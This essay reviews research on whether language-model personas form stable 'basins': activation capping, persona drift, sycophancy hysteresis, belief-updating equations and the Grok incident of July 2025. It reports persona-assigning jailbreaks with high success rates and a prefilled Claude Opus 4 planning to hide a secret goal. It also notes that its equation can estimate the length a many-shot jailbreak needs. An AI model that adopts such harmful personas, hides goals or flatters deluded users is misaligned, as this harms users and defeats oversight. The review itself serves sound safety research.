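Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis and τ is the limit. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 7, the minimum of 7 − 10 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases. Because the method sets a lower limit, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it a floor and uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

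The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience and said family members were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" without the cap, but discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour with it. The cap also made models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character, with little effect on four tests of ability.

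However, these results are weak evidence for a basin, because an imposed limit would stop the drift whether or not there was one. Lu and colleagues tried four values for the limit and chose the one that best balanced preventing harmful answers with preserving ability, rather than looking for a natural boundary. The chosen value was close to the Assistant's average position, whereas the edge of a basin would be some distance from its centre.

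Capping could still help researchers look for a basin if they removed the limit partway through a conversation. Suppose they held a model near the Assistant for ten turns while a user tried to push it away, then removed the limit and sent neutral messages. If the model moved away, only the limit had been keeping it there. If it stayed, there might be a basin, but the ten assistant-like replies in its context might also be keeping it there. To tell which, the researchers would have to compare it with a model that had the same replies in its context but had never been capped.

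### Loosely tethered, or resistant?

Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant region. Beckmann and Butlin suggest nearly the opposite, calling the region sticky, "as though the model resists being drawn away from a stable resting point".

Both descriptions assume a pull toward the Assistant persona but differ on its strength, k. But Beckmann and Butlin's evidence, that the model left this persona only under pressure, is compatible with any value of k, including 0. Even the model's steadiness in coding conversations is poor evidence of resistance, because coding requests alone may keep it near the Assistant.

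Lu and colleagues have the better case on how easily models move. Some of the messages that accompanied drift were quite ordinary, such as a user describing how badly their hands shook in a pottery class, so a model can move along the axis without being attacked. But a tether would also pull the model back, and their drift measurements don't establish that anything does.

Drift in the other direction, from an assigned role back to the default, offers some support for a pull towards the default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that models often lose an assigned role gradually as a conversation grows, and that some return to their usual way of responding. One proposed cause is that the model attends less to the original instruction as more text accumulates. If so, the return may reflect a weaker push towards the role rather than a stronger pull towards the Assistant. Either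 way, these models tend to return to the default when an instruction's influence weakens, which is at least what we would expect if the Assistant were an attractor.

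## Does a model return to its usual character after it has left it?

A model with only one stable character would return to it once nothing was pushing it away. If there were a second basin, a model pushed far enough would stay in its new character after the push ended, and would need an opposite push to bring it back. Several studies report that models recover poorly after a conversation has gone wrong. But few measured character, and in most, the text that caused the trouble was still in the model's context.

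### What a second basin would add

One of the simplest equations with two stable states is

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Here x is the state, dx/dt is how fast and in which direction it is moving, and u is a push from outside. The value −1 stands for the Assistant, and +1 stands for some other character. Without a push, the state can rest at either value. It can also stay at exactly 0, but any small disturbance moves it away. At x = 0.1, for example, dx/dt is about +0.1, so the state moves away from 0 until it reaches +1.

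Suppose the model starts as the Assistant and the push slowly grows, then shrinks and reverses. The table shows where the state settles at each step.

| Push (u) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.79 | +1.16 | +1.13 | +1.09 | +1.00 | +0.79 | −1.16 |

The pull back towards the Assistant is strongest at x = −0.58, where it reaches 0.385. If the push u exceeds this, the state jumps to the other side, where the pull is towards the new character. It jumps back only when u falls below −0.385. The state therefore depends on earlier pushes as well as the current one, which is called hysteresis. At u = 0.2, for example, the state is at −0.88 as the push rises and at +1.09 as the push falls again after the jump.

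By contrast, a system with only one resting point for each push, as with the steady offset in persona drift, ends up there whatever happened before. If it settles slowly, it can look stuck for a while, so an experimenter has to wait before concluding that it has a second basin.

To apply this to a chat model, we have to decide what counts as the push, u. Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that a language model receives only its current input, so any lasting identity has to be rebuilt from outside traces such as the conversation history. If u is the whole context, hysteresis is impossible, because the same text gives the same probabilities for the next word unless somebody has edited the cache. Hysteresis is possible only if u is something narrower, such as the latest messages or the developer's current instructions, and the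 rest of the conversation acts as the state.

### Wrong answers that outlast the pressure

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) borrows the term hysteresis for a study of factual questions. A simulated user argued for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, first weakly and then insistently. The user then asked the model to ignore the pressure and answer from factual knowledge. Sycophancy hysteresis is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer after this request, minus the probability it assigns to that answer in a fresh conversation.

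Across seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, the average gap was 0.303. After neutral dialogue, the gap was −0.007, so the length of the dialogue alone doesn't explain the effect. In other controls, where the false answer was in the context but the user didn't push for it, the gap ranged from 0.046 to 0.165.

The average combines very different results. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a fresh conversation, 92% under pressure and 75% after the reset. On the other set, Qwen2.5 7B's probability for the wrong answer rose from 10% to 93% under pressure and fell to 11% after the reset.

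Shnaidman then tried other ways of undoing the pressure across 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if its answers closely matched those from a fresh conversation.

| Attempted repair | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System instruction to disregard the pressure | 2 of 14 |
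| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Factual restatement of the task replaces it | 12 of 14 |
| Pressure removed from the context | 14 of 14 |

The result in the last row is expected whether or not personas are attractor basins, because deleting the conversation removes both the pressure and any state the pressure created.

Partial deletion is more informative. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 after deleting the strongest message, 0.278 after deleting the two strongest levels of pressure, and 0.001 after deleting all the pressure. We would expect this if the remaining messages were still influencing the model, though an average over five combinations could hide sudden changes in each.

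The models recovered when Shnaidman left the history in place but added trusted evidence for the right answer, with accuracy rising from 37% to 93%. A strong enough opposite push would also bring a two-basin system back, so this result doesn't show whether the models have two basins.

None of this was a test of character, only of factual answers.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, make the stronger claim that conversational history can leave a model "geometrically trapped". They measured refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. For refusal, for example, they added the probability that a refusal follows a refusal to the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the model never switches. It averaged 1.31 across the three behaviours, and was about 1.58 for refusal and 1.13 for hallucination.

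Even the figure for refusal describes a state that tends to persist but eventually ends. In a simple two-state model, the excess over 1 is the share of the starting state's influence that carries over from each turn to the next. With an excess of 0.58, 58% remains after one turn and about 7% after five. Simhi and colleagues found that turns before the most recent one had some influence of their own, so the real effect may last longer.

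Much of the persistence may also have come from the order of the questions. The researchers put similar questions next to one another, and a model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, even if it has no memory of the first. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions after turns that had shown the behaviour and after turns that had not. In this better test, the sums for refusal were 1.17 and 1.05 on the two sets of questions, so history still had an effect, but apparently a much smaller one.

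The "geometric" part of the claim is based on the angle between the model's average activations when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.78. But the angle measures how much the activations differ between the two kinds of reply, so it doesn't show that anything keeps the model in one of them.

### A conversation can recover without the persona

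Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied the identity a model speaks as, which is closer to character. The study began by accident, when Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It had just processed a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether it has anything to do.

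A software fault caused the failure. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, described Paul when the program started a session, but the program left the description out whenever it resumed one. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetition made the model gradually lose the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 attempts that included the description on every turn, one of which replayed the original conversation word for word.

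When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat did, and using more heartbeats, up to fifteen, didn't raise the rate. In 20 other sessions, a conversation with many references to Paul replaced the heartbeat, and the model never began treating Paul as another person.

This is a form of hysteresis relative to the system prompt, because the same instructions produced different identities after different histories. But those histories were still in the context, so they were part of the model's input. Restoring Paul's description mid-conversation also brought Paul back in all five sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. Either the model hadn't settled firmly into the other identity, or the description was strong enough to move it out of that identity.

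In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent, which then seemed to recover. The same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and the recovery was often superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who he was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt had always described Paul. He chose this scoring after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gave a similar contrast (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

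He calls this latent identity reversion. A study of recovery therefore can't rely on whether the conversation sounds normal again. Perrier and Bennett describe a related problem with testing an agent's name, role and rules separately. The agent may pass every test because the right information is in its context each time, yet never make a decision with all three in context at once.

The agents in these experiments had lost an assigned persona and returned to the default, Claude. This supports the idea of a pull towards the usual character, but the coding tool's system prompt of 27,478 characters remained in place and may have made a return to Claude more likely.

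Longer dialogues show a similar return. In *Persistent Personas?*, de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found that models with assigned personas gradually answered more like the same models without personas. This affected refusals as well as style. The personas at first made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the models' refusal rate later rose towards that seen without personas.

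If a persona fades only because its description loses influence as text accumulates, repeating the description should bring it back. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports 200 conversations in which the full description was inserted again three times, but the average persona score still fell from 26.3 to 13.2. General reminders of this kind slowed the decline by 22–38% compared with no intervention, while instructions about specific behaviours slowed it by 87%.

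So the distance of the original description can't be the whole explanation. A pull towards the Assistant would explain the rest, but so would the model imitating its own recent replies. The specific instructions worked, which also suggests that a general description may not tell the model clearly enough what to do next.

### Summaries and reminders

When a coding session becomes too long, the software replaces older text with a shorter summary. This is called compaction, and it seems like a natural test of whether a change in the model's manner persists, since it removes much of the text that caused the change. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions in their 57 coding sessions. On average, the gap between answers after real sessions and answers after filler text changed by −0.03 on their scale of 0 to 3, within the ±0.08 they had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

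However, a summary of coding work is still text about coding work. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the original session did. A summary might therefore have the same effect even if no inner state remained after the original text was deleted.

A short reminder was much more effective. The researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. It stated that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, then gave an example of a one-line command. Scores rose almost to the top of the scale on nearly all the models, and the researchers did not detect the effect fading over the conversation lengths they tested.

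In the two-state equation, a lasting effect from a brief push would suggest that the model had crossed back into its original basin, but this reminder stayed in the context and kept acting. It also came close to dictating the answers, because one question was about the model's favourite programming language. Models that had barely drifted improved too. On a separate set of formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder is a general reset rather than a specific fix for drift. They say they measured a manner of answering, not an underlying persona.

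### Returning to the topic

Models sometimes resist steering too. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday matters while steering them, at every token, towards an unrelated concept. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the concept of body positions. The model began its answer with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sound explanation of probability.

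This model explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of its 4,877 steered responses. Each of the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

This is resistance to a push, but it differs from a return to a persona in three ways:

- The steering never stopped. The experiment shows what a model can do under a constant push, not where it goes after the push ends.
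- The user's question remained in the context and specified the right topic. A model that goes back to the question is following its input.
- The steering changed the subject, not the speaker. Noticing an error, admitting it and then answering the question is what we would expect of the Assistant, so the model may never have left that persona.

As a useful control, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore sometimes enough to prompt a correction, and steering made corrections rarer and less successful.

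They also asked why the model stayed on topic after a restart even though the steering continued. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it and 30.4 when it followed ordinary on-topic text. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be especially helpful context, or from some internal mechanism. Studies of personas could use the same method to measure how much of a lasting character comes from the text alone.

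### Text that is both push and state

The most direct claim about a second character comes from a 2026 post by Ududec and colleagues, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. Beckmann and Butlin cite it for the finding that a model is difficult to steer back once it has entered an evil persona during a conversation. This claim is about a change within a conversation, whereas the question of whether developers can reverse harmful fine-tuning is about a change to the weights.

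However, being "difficult to steer back" is evidence for a basin only if the difficulty is greater than belief updating alone would predict. If twenty examples of harmful advice bring out an evil persona, one ordinary request probably won't remove it, because the examples are still in the context and, on the belief-updating account, still count as evidence. A basin should keep the persona going even after the examples are gone.

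The main difficulty in testing whether a model recovers is that the same text in a conversation can be both the push and the state. In the two-state equation these are separate quantities, so an experimenter can set the push, u, to 0 and watch the state, x. In a conversation, a user's provocative message remains a push for as long as the model can attend to it, and the model's replies to it, along with their entries in the cache, carry the new character forward. If the character lasts, the conversation may be sustaining it, or the push may never have ended.

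A character can seem to persist through a conversation even when the history hardly matters. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared models that answered a series of questions in one long conversation with models that answered each question in a fresh chat. In both cases, the models kept returning to the same themes, such as their training and fear of replacement, and the themes were 96.4% as strong overall in the fresh chats as in the long conversation. The questions were enough to bring out most of the troubled character each time, so the long conversation alone would not show that the model had settled into it. History did affect the trend, as the themes became denser over the long conversation and sparser over the series of fresh chats.

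### A test that would separate them

Deleting the whole conversation removes too much, and adding a reset request removes nothing. A better test would delete the push but keep the replies that the model wrote after it ended. It could have four steps:

1. Push the model into another character by steering it or with a fixed script of user messages. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses scripts whose later messages are composed before the model has replied, so the simulated user can't react to the new character and reinforce it. The last question also makes sense on its own, so researchers can ask it word for word in a fresh chat for comparison.
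2. Stop pushing, and have the model answer ten neutral messages.
3. Delete everything before those ten messages, and rebuild the cache from the text that remains. Only the ten later replies can now carry the character.
4. Continue for ten more messages, delete the previous ten, and repeat. At each stage, ask separate copies of the conversation the same questions on unrelated subjects.

If the original text was keeping the model in character, each batch of replies should be less in character than the one before, and the model should return to the Assistant after a few rounds. If the character is an attractor basin, each batch would restore it fully, so it would survive repeated deletions.

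Researchers could then vary the starting point by mixing replies in the new character with replies from the Assistant. If the Assistant is again at −1 and the new character is at +1, the three possible arrangements would lead to different final positions.

| Starting position | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Assistant is stable | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both characters are stable | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
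| Nothing pulls the model either way | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

As in the steering experiments, averages could hide two separate characters, so the researchers would have to look at each conversation.

Shnaidman's partial deletions are the closest to this design, but they came just before a single final question, so they couldn't show whether the model's later replies would have made the wrong answer persist.

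The test would also need a control conversation in which the model never left the Assistant character but the same deletions were made, since a transcript that begins in the middle might itself change how a model behaves. The neutral messages are harder to choose. Questions about food or the weather would be better than practical requests of the kind that Lu and colleagues linked to the Assistant, because either character could answer them in its own way. A model that "recovered" while answering practical requests might only be responding to the latest request. If a different set of neutral questions led the model to a different character, the questions themselves would be influencing which character appeared.

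## Why can a prompt change a model's character suddenly?

A single message can turn a polite assistant into a speaker with very different values. If personas are basins, the message has pushed the model over a ridge into another basin. The belief-updating account, on which a model uses its context as evidence about who should be speaking, also predicts sudden changes, but without a ridge. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) writes a version of this account as an equation and tests it on five personas.

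### Adding up the evidence

Suppose there are only two possibilities: either a certain persona, such as a psychopath, is answering the next question, or it isn't. The odds of the persona are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule tells us how evidence changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the persona is speaking ÷ its probability if the persona isn't speaking)

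Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −3 to about 5%, and +3 to about 95%. Moving from −9 to −3 takes as much evidence as moving from −3 to +3. But the first move raises the probability only from 0.01% to 5%, which a user would hardly notice, while the second raises it from 5% to 95%, which almost reverses the model's behaviour.

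The equation has three terms:

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The term b is the starting value, with no examples or steering, and it is well below 0 for a persona that post-training suppresses. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives separate evidence that models start with a bias toward the Assistant. When a model in its default state processed text written in another role, it at first assigned the text a much lower probability than it would have with the matching role prompt. The effect faded as the text continued.

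The last term is the evidence from the context, where N is the number of examples, each a question with the answer the persona would give. If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly and the examples were independent, 100 examples would count 100 times as much as one. In real models each further example adds less, so the equation raises N to a power below 1. The number γ sets how much the first example counts, and α sets how quickly later examples count for less. This discount is based on earlier experiments with models, not on Bayes' rule, so the equation is only loosely Bayesian.

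The first term is the effect of steering, where m is the steering strength and a is how strongly the persona responds. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along the persona's direction. Adding m times that direction then raises the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. They interpret this as a change in the model's prior belief, its belief before seeing any evidence.

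The persona becomes more likely than its alternative when the log odds pass 0. At that point, the evidence exactly cancels the other two terms, so γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b). Solving for N gives the number of examples at the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering, the crossover comes at 6², or 36 examples. The table shows the probability of the persona at three steering strengths.

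| Examples in context | 0 | 9 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the persona (m = −1) | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| No steering (m = 0) | 0.2% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| Steering towards the persona (m = 1) | 2% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99% |

Steering of 1 raises the probability by less than two percentage points with no examples, but from 12% to 50% with 16 examples. An experimenter who tested it only without examples might conclude that it does almost nothing.

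### How well the equation predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether a statement was something it would say. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements, so a model couldn't match the persona by always answering yes. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and tried 33 steering strengths. For each combination, they drew 100 random sets of examples and recorded the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question.

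They fitted the equation's four numbers to the average results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the averages at the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The correlation with behaviour was almost the same in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma.

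The equation worked equally well for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match a persona after only a few examples. Each example may count for more in a larger model. If γ were 3 instead of 1 in the calculation above, the probability would rise from 5% to 95% between 1 and 9 examples, rather than between 9 and 81.

People can sometimes overcome a model's safety training with a long prompt full of examples of bad behaviour, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. The equation that predicts the crossover can estimate how long such a prompt has to be and how much steering would delay the change.

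However, the equation works only within limits. When the steering was too strong, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, as if the model were guessing. The usable range was about twice as wide for the first three personas as for the other two. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Because the researchers fitted the equation separately to each persona, the high correlations don't show that it could predict a crossover for an untested persona.

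A model can also choose a persona's answer to a yes-or-no question without having the persona's character. It might learn to agree with callous statements and still give kind and careful advice about tax. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on sentences about finance, so the model had to learn the labels' new meanings from examples. The equation predicted the results with a correlation of 0.96, although no persona was involved, so it seems to describe how models learn from examples in general. This supports the equation as an explanation of sudden change, but leaves open whether personas have some further stability of their own.

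The equation also compares only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else, so it can't predict whether a model that stops being the Assistant becomes a psychopath, a nihilist or a blend of the two.

### A steep curve without a ridge

Nothing in the equation pulls the model towards either end of the curve. Near the unsteered crossover in the worked example, each further example in the prompt adds only about two percentage points. The rise looks much more abrupt on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 9 to 81 examples is the same as from 1 to 9.

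Bigelow and colleagues call the areas on either side of the crossover distinct "phases". The boundary between them is the line where the probability is 50%, and a model can stay there as easily as anywhere else. If it were a boundary between attractor basins, the slightest push would move the model into one basin or the other.

Their experiments weren't designed to find a ridge. Every measurement started with a fresh context, the experimenters supplied all the examples, and the model gave one answer, so it had no chance to settle into a character or resist being moved out of one. As in the steering experiments, a smooth average could also hide sudden jumps.

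Giving the model examples both for and against the persona could separate the accounts. In the full version of the equation, examples against the persona cancel examples for it, and their order makes no difference. With the numbers used above, 64 examples for the persona bring its probability to 88%. If 36 examples against it follow, the net evidence falls to (64 − 36) ÷ √100 = 2.8, and the probability drops to 4%. The same hundred examples in a thoroughly mixed order also give 4%. If there were two basins, the model could instead show hysteresis, where the result depends on the order. The first sequence could carry the model over the ridge and leave it there, while the mixed sequence might never move it far enough. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this, because they used only examples that agreed with the persona.

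Showing that order matters wouldn't be enough to establish a basin, because models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. For example, a model may give more weight to recent text. This would bring it back to the Assistant sooner than the equation predicts, whereas a basin would delay its return, so it matters whether the model returns earlier or later than predicted.

### When a model's own replies count as evidence

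If a model treats its earlier replies in a conversation as evidence about its character, it writes much of that evidence itself. One unusual reply then makes another more likely, and the model could keep the same persona whether or not attractor basins exist.

Suppose a hostile persona writes a rude reply 80% of the time and the Assistant does so 20% of the time. A rude reply is four times as likely under the hostile persona, so it multiplies the odds of that persona by 4. A polite reply divides them by 4. Starting from 50%, the probability of the hostile persona rises to 80% after one rude reply, 94% after two and 98% after three. If the model keeps writing, the probability ends up near 0% or 100% in almost every conversation, even though the updating rule has no ridge between the two personas.

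The two accounts would still differ in the average over many conversations. If the probability that the character is rude is 80%, the next reply is rude in 68% of cases, which raises the probability to 94%, and polite in 32%, which lowers it to 50%. The average is still 80%. Statisticians call this the martingale property: an exact Bayesian's probabilities don't change on average when it reads its own predictions. With two basins, the average would move up from any point above the ridge and down from any point below it.

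*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used the martingale property to test how models learn from examples. The property held over short samples, but over longer ones the models' predictions drifted in some settings. A similar drift in an experiment on personas would therefore show that there are basins only if it led away from a particular boundary on both sides.

The accounts also differ on whether a character becomes harder to change back the longer a model stays in it. If the model is updating a belief, each new reply adds evidence, so changing the character back should keep getting harder, though by less each time. If the character is a basin, the height of the ridge doesn't depend on how long the model has been there, so once the model has settled, the same push should be enough to move it out after five replies or fifty.

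The way software chooses the model's words can blur this distinction. If it always chose the more likely kind of reply, a 60% belief in the hostile persona would produce a rude reply, which would raise the belief to 86%. At 40%, the reply would be polite and the belief would fall to 14%. Belief updating would then create two basins, with a ridge at 50%.

Chat models generally choose words with some randomness, but in their own replies one word is usually far more likely than the others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is 0 when only one token is possible. In Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 while the model wrote its own chat replies and 1.74 while it processed ordinary web text. An entropy of 1.74 is like choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. A chat model may therefore be closer to the version with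 basins than the average behaviour of an exact Bayesian would suggest, although a model can be sure of its next word without always choosing the likeliest character.

G. and Lindsey also found that models respond differently to text they have written themselves. Five models each processed answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the others. Each had the lowest entropy, meaning it was most confident about the next word, on its own answers. They then had one model write as eight personas and process the text as each of them. Entropy was lower when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base version of the model. This fits the idea that text in character makes a model more confident about how to continue in that character, especially as the Assistant. However, these experiments did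 not measure whether an unusual reply made further unusual replies more likely.

Text that an experimenter inserts into a model's output can quickly change how the model behaves. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model*, the experimenters began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with part of a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by saying its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and then planned how to keep it secret. Its visible answer to the user was harmless. We can't tell from a single reply whether the new character was hiding its goal or the Assistant had written the answer.

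Simhi and colleagues looked for traces of earlier replies in a model's activations. When a model switched between two kinds of behaviour, such as refusing and complying, its activations turned through only about 77% of the angle between the two on average. They take this as a sign that the model retains some of its previous state. But a model is probably most likely to switch on borderline questions, which might produce in-between activations regardless of the earlier replies.

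A more direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies and keep the user's messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did this with 2,973 conversations. It replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. It compared scores on tasks and included a control for length, because replacing the replies makes the conversation much shorter. The same method would work for character. If a new character disappeared along with the earlier replies, those replies must have helped to sustain it. If it remained, the user's messages were enough to sustain it.

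### Jailbreaks that assign a character

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would be willing to help. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of such a character and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Another model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

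The jailbreaks produced harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without them. A single prompt therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by between 40 and 1,500. In the worked example, changing the odds of the persona by that much would take between 14 and 54 examples. A description of a character can do this in one step because it specifies directly what the model would otherwise have to infer from the examples.

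But the prompt is an instruction, and a model may follow it by playing a role. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model that merely plays a villain still refuses harmful requests, so by that standard these prompts often did more than assign a role. Lu and colleagues would also have had to ask the model about unrelated subjects to show that its underlying persona had changed. The instruction stayed in place while the model answered, so the experiment can't show whether the new character would have lasted without it.

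Steering the models towards the Assistant considerably reduced the number of harmful answers. Refusals became only slightly more common in some models, and most of the time the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama was told to be a violent activist and asked how to disrupt certain businesses. Without steering, it recommended sabotage, but with steering it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators. The steered answer mixes the assigned character with the Assistant, which is easier to explain as a matter of degree than as a jump between two separate characters, although one broad basin could include both kinds of answer.

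Lu and colleagues also tried capping, which stops the activations from falling below a set level on the Assistant Axis. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because they tuned the cap on these same measures, the reduction might be smaller for other jailbreaks. Even a 60% cut would leave the jailbreaks with a success rate of 26% to 35%, far above the rate for the bare questions.

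One reason may be that the axis measures a model's distance from the Assistant, not which character it has become. When Qwen played roles before answering harmful questions, this distance accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm, so the angel and demon could be equally distant and still behave differently. Qwen very rarely gave a harmful answer if it had stayed near the Assistant while playing its role, so moving away from the Assistant seems to make harm possible but not inevitable. The angel and demon could be in separate basins at the same distance from the Assistant, but they could also be different points in a continuous space with more than one dimension.

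A prompt's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from a malicious character. Prompts that matched the character's outlook could then bring it out without telling the model to play a role or openly asking for anything unsafe. The successful prompts activated the model's internal direction for the character, while direct harmful requests left it close to its normal level. On the belief-updating account, fine-tuning had raised the starting odds of this character, so a little evidence was enough. Fine-tuning might instead have created a basin that the prompts pushed the model into. The experiment doesn't favour either explanation, because the prompts stayed in the context.

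### What happened to Grok in July 2025

When a chatbot changes character in public, the cause is often hard to establish. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Adolf Hitler (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*).

Grok's instructions had changed before it seemed to slip suddenly into another persona. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that the instructions were for Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. xAI said this had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including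 "unsavory" ones, instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

This explanation fits the belief-updating account well. The instruction made the tone of the thread strong evidence of how Grok should speak, so an extremist thread produced an extremist reply. However, it doesn't count against basins, because a strong enough push would also move a model out of one. It would have been more useful to see whether Grok kept its new character after the instructions changed back. But xAI disabled the chatbot before removing the old instructions, so nobody outside the company could see how the same conversations would have continued.

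The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a separate change a few days earlier, when xAI's published instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. But in a 12 July post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. Both statements can be true if the instructions set off the change and the model's training had made that character easy to bring out. Both come from people with an interest in how the public understood the event,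 and outsiders can't rerun it to check them.

The episode also affected Grok's next version. According to Willison (2025), xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had no answer and searched the web, where it found a popular meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". An earlier version's public statements had become evidence for Grok 4 about its own identity. This could happen without any persona persisting inside a model, because a record of the statements remained online. xAI responded by changing the instructions again.

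## Does harmful fine-tuning move a model into a second stable character?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so unlike a prompt, it can alter every later conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's candidate basins include the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. Different harmful datasets push models in a similar direction, but the resulting models differ in character, and a little ordinary training often removes most of the change.

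### From insecure code to general malice

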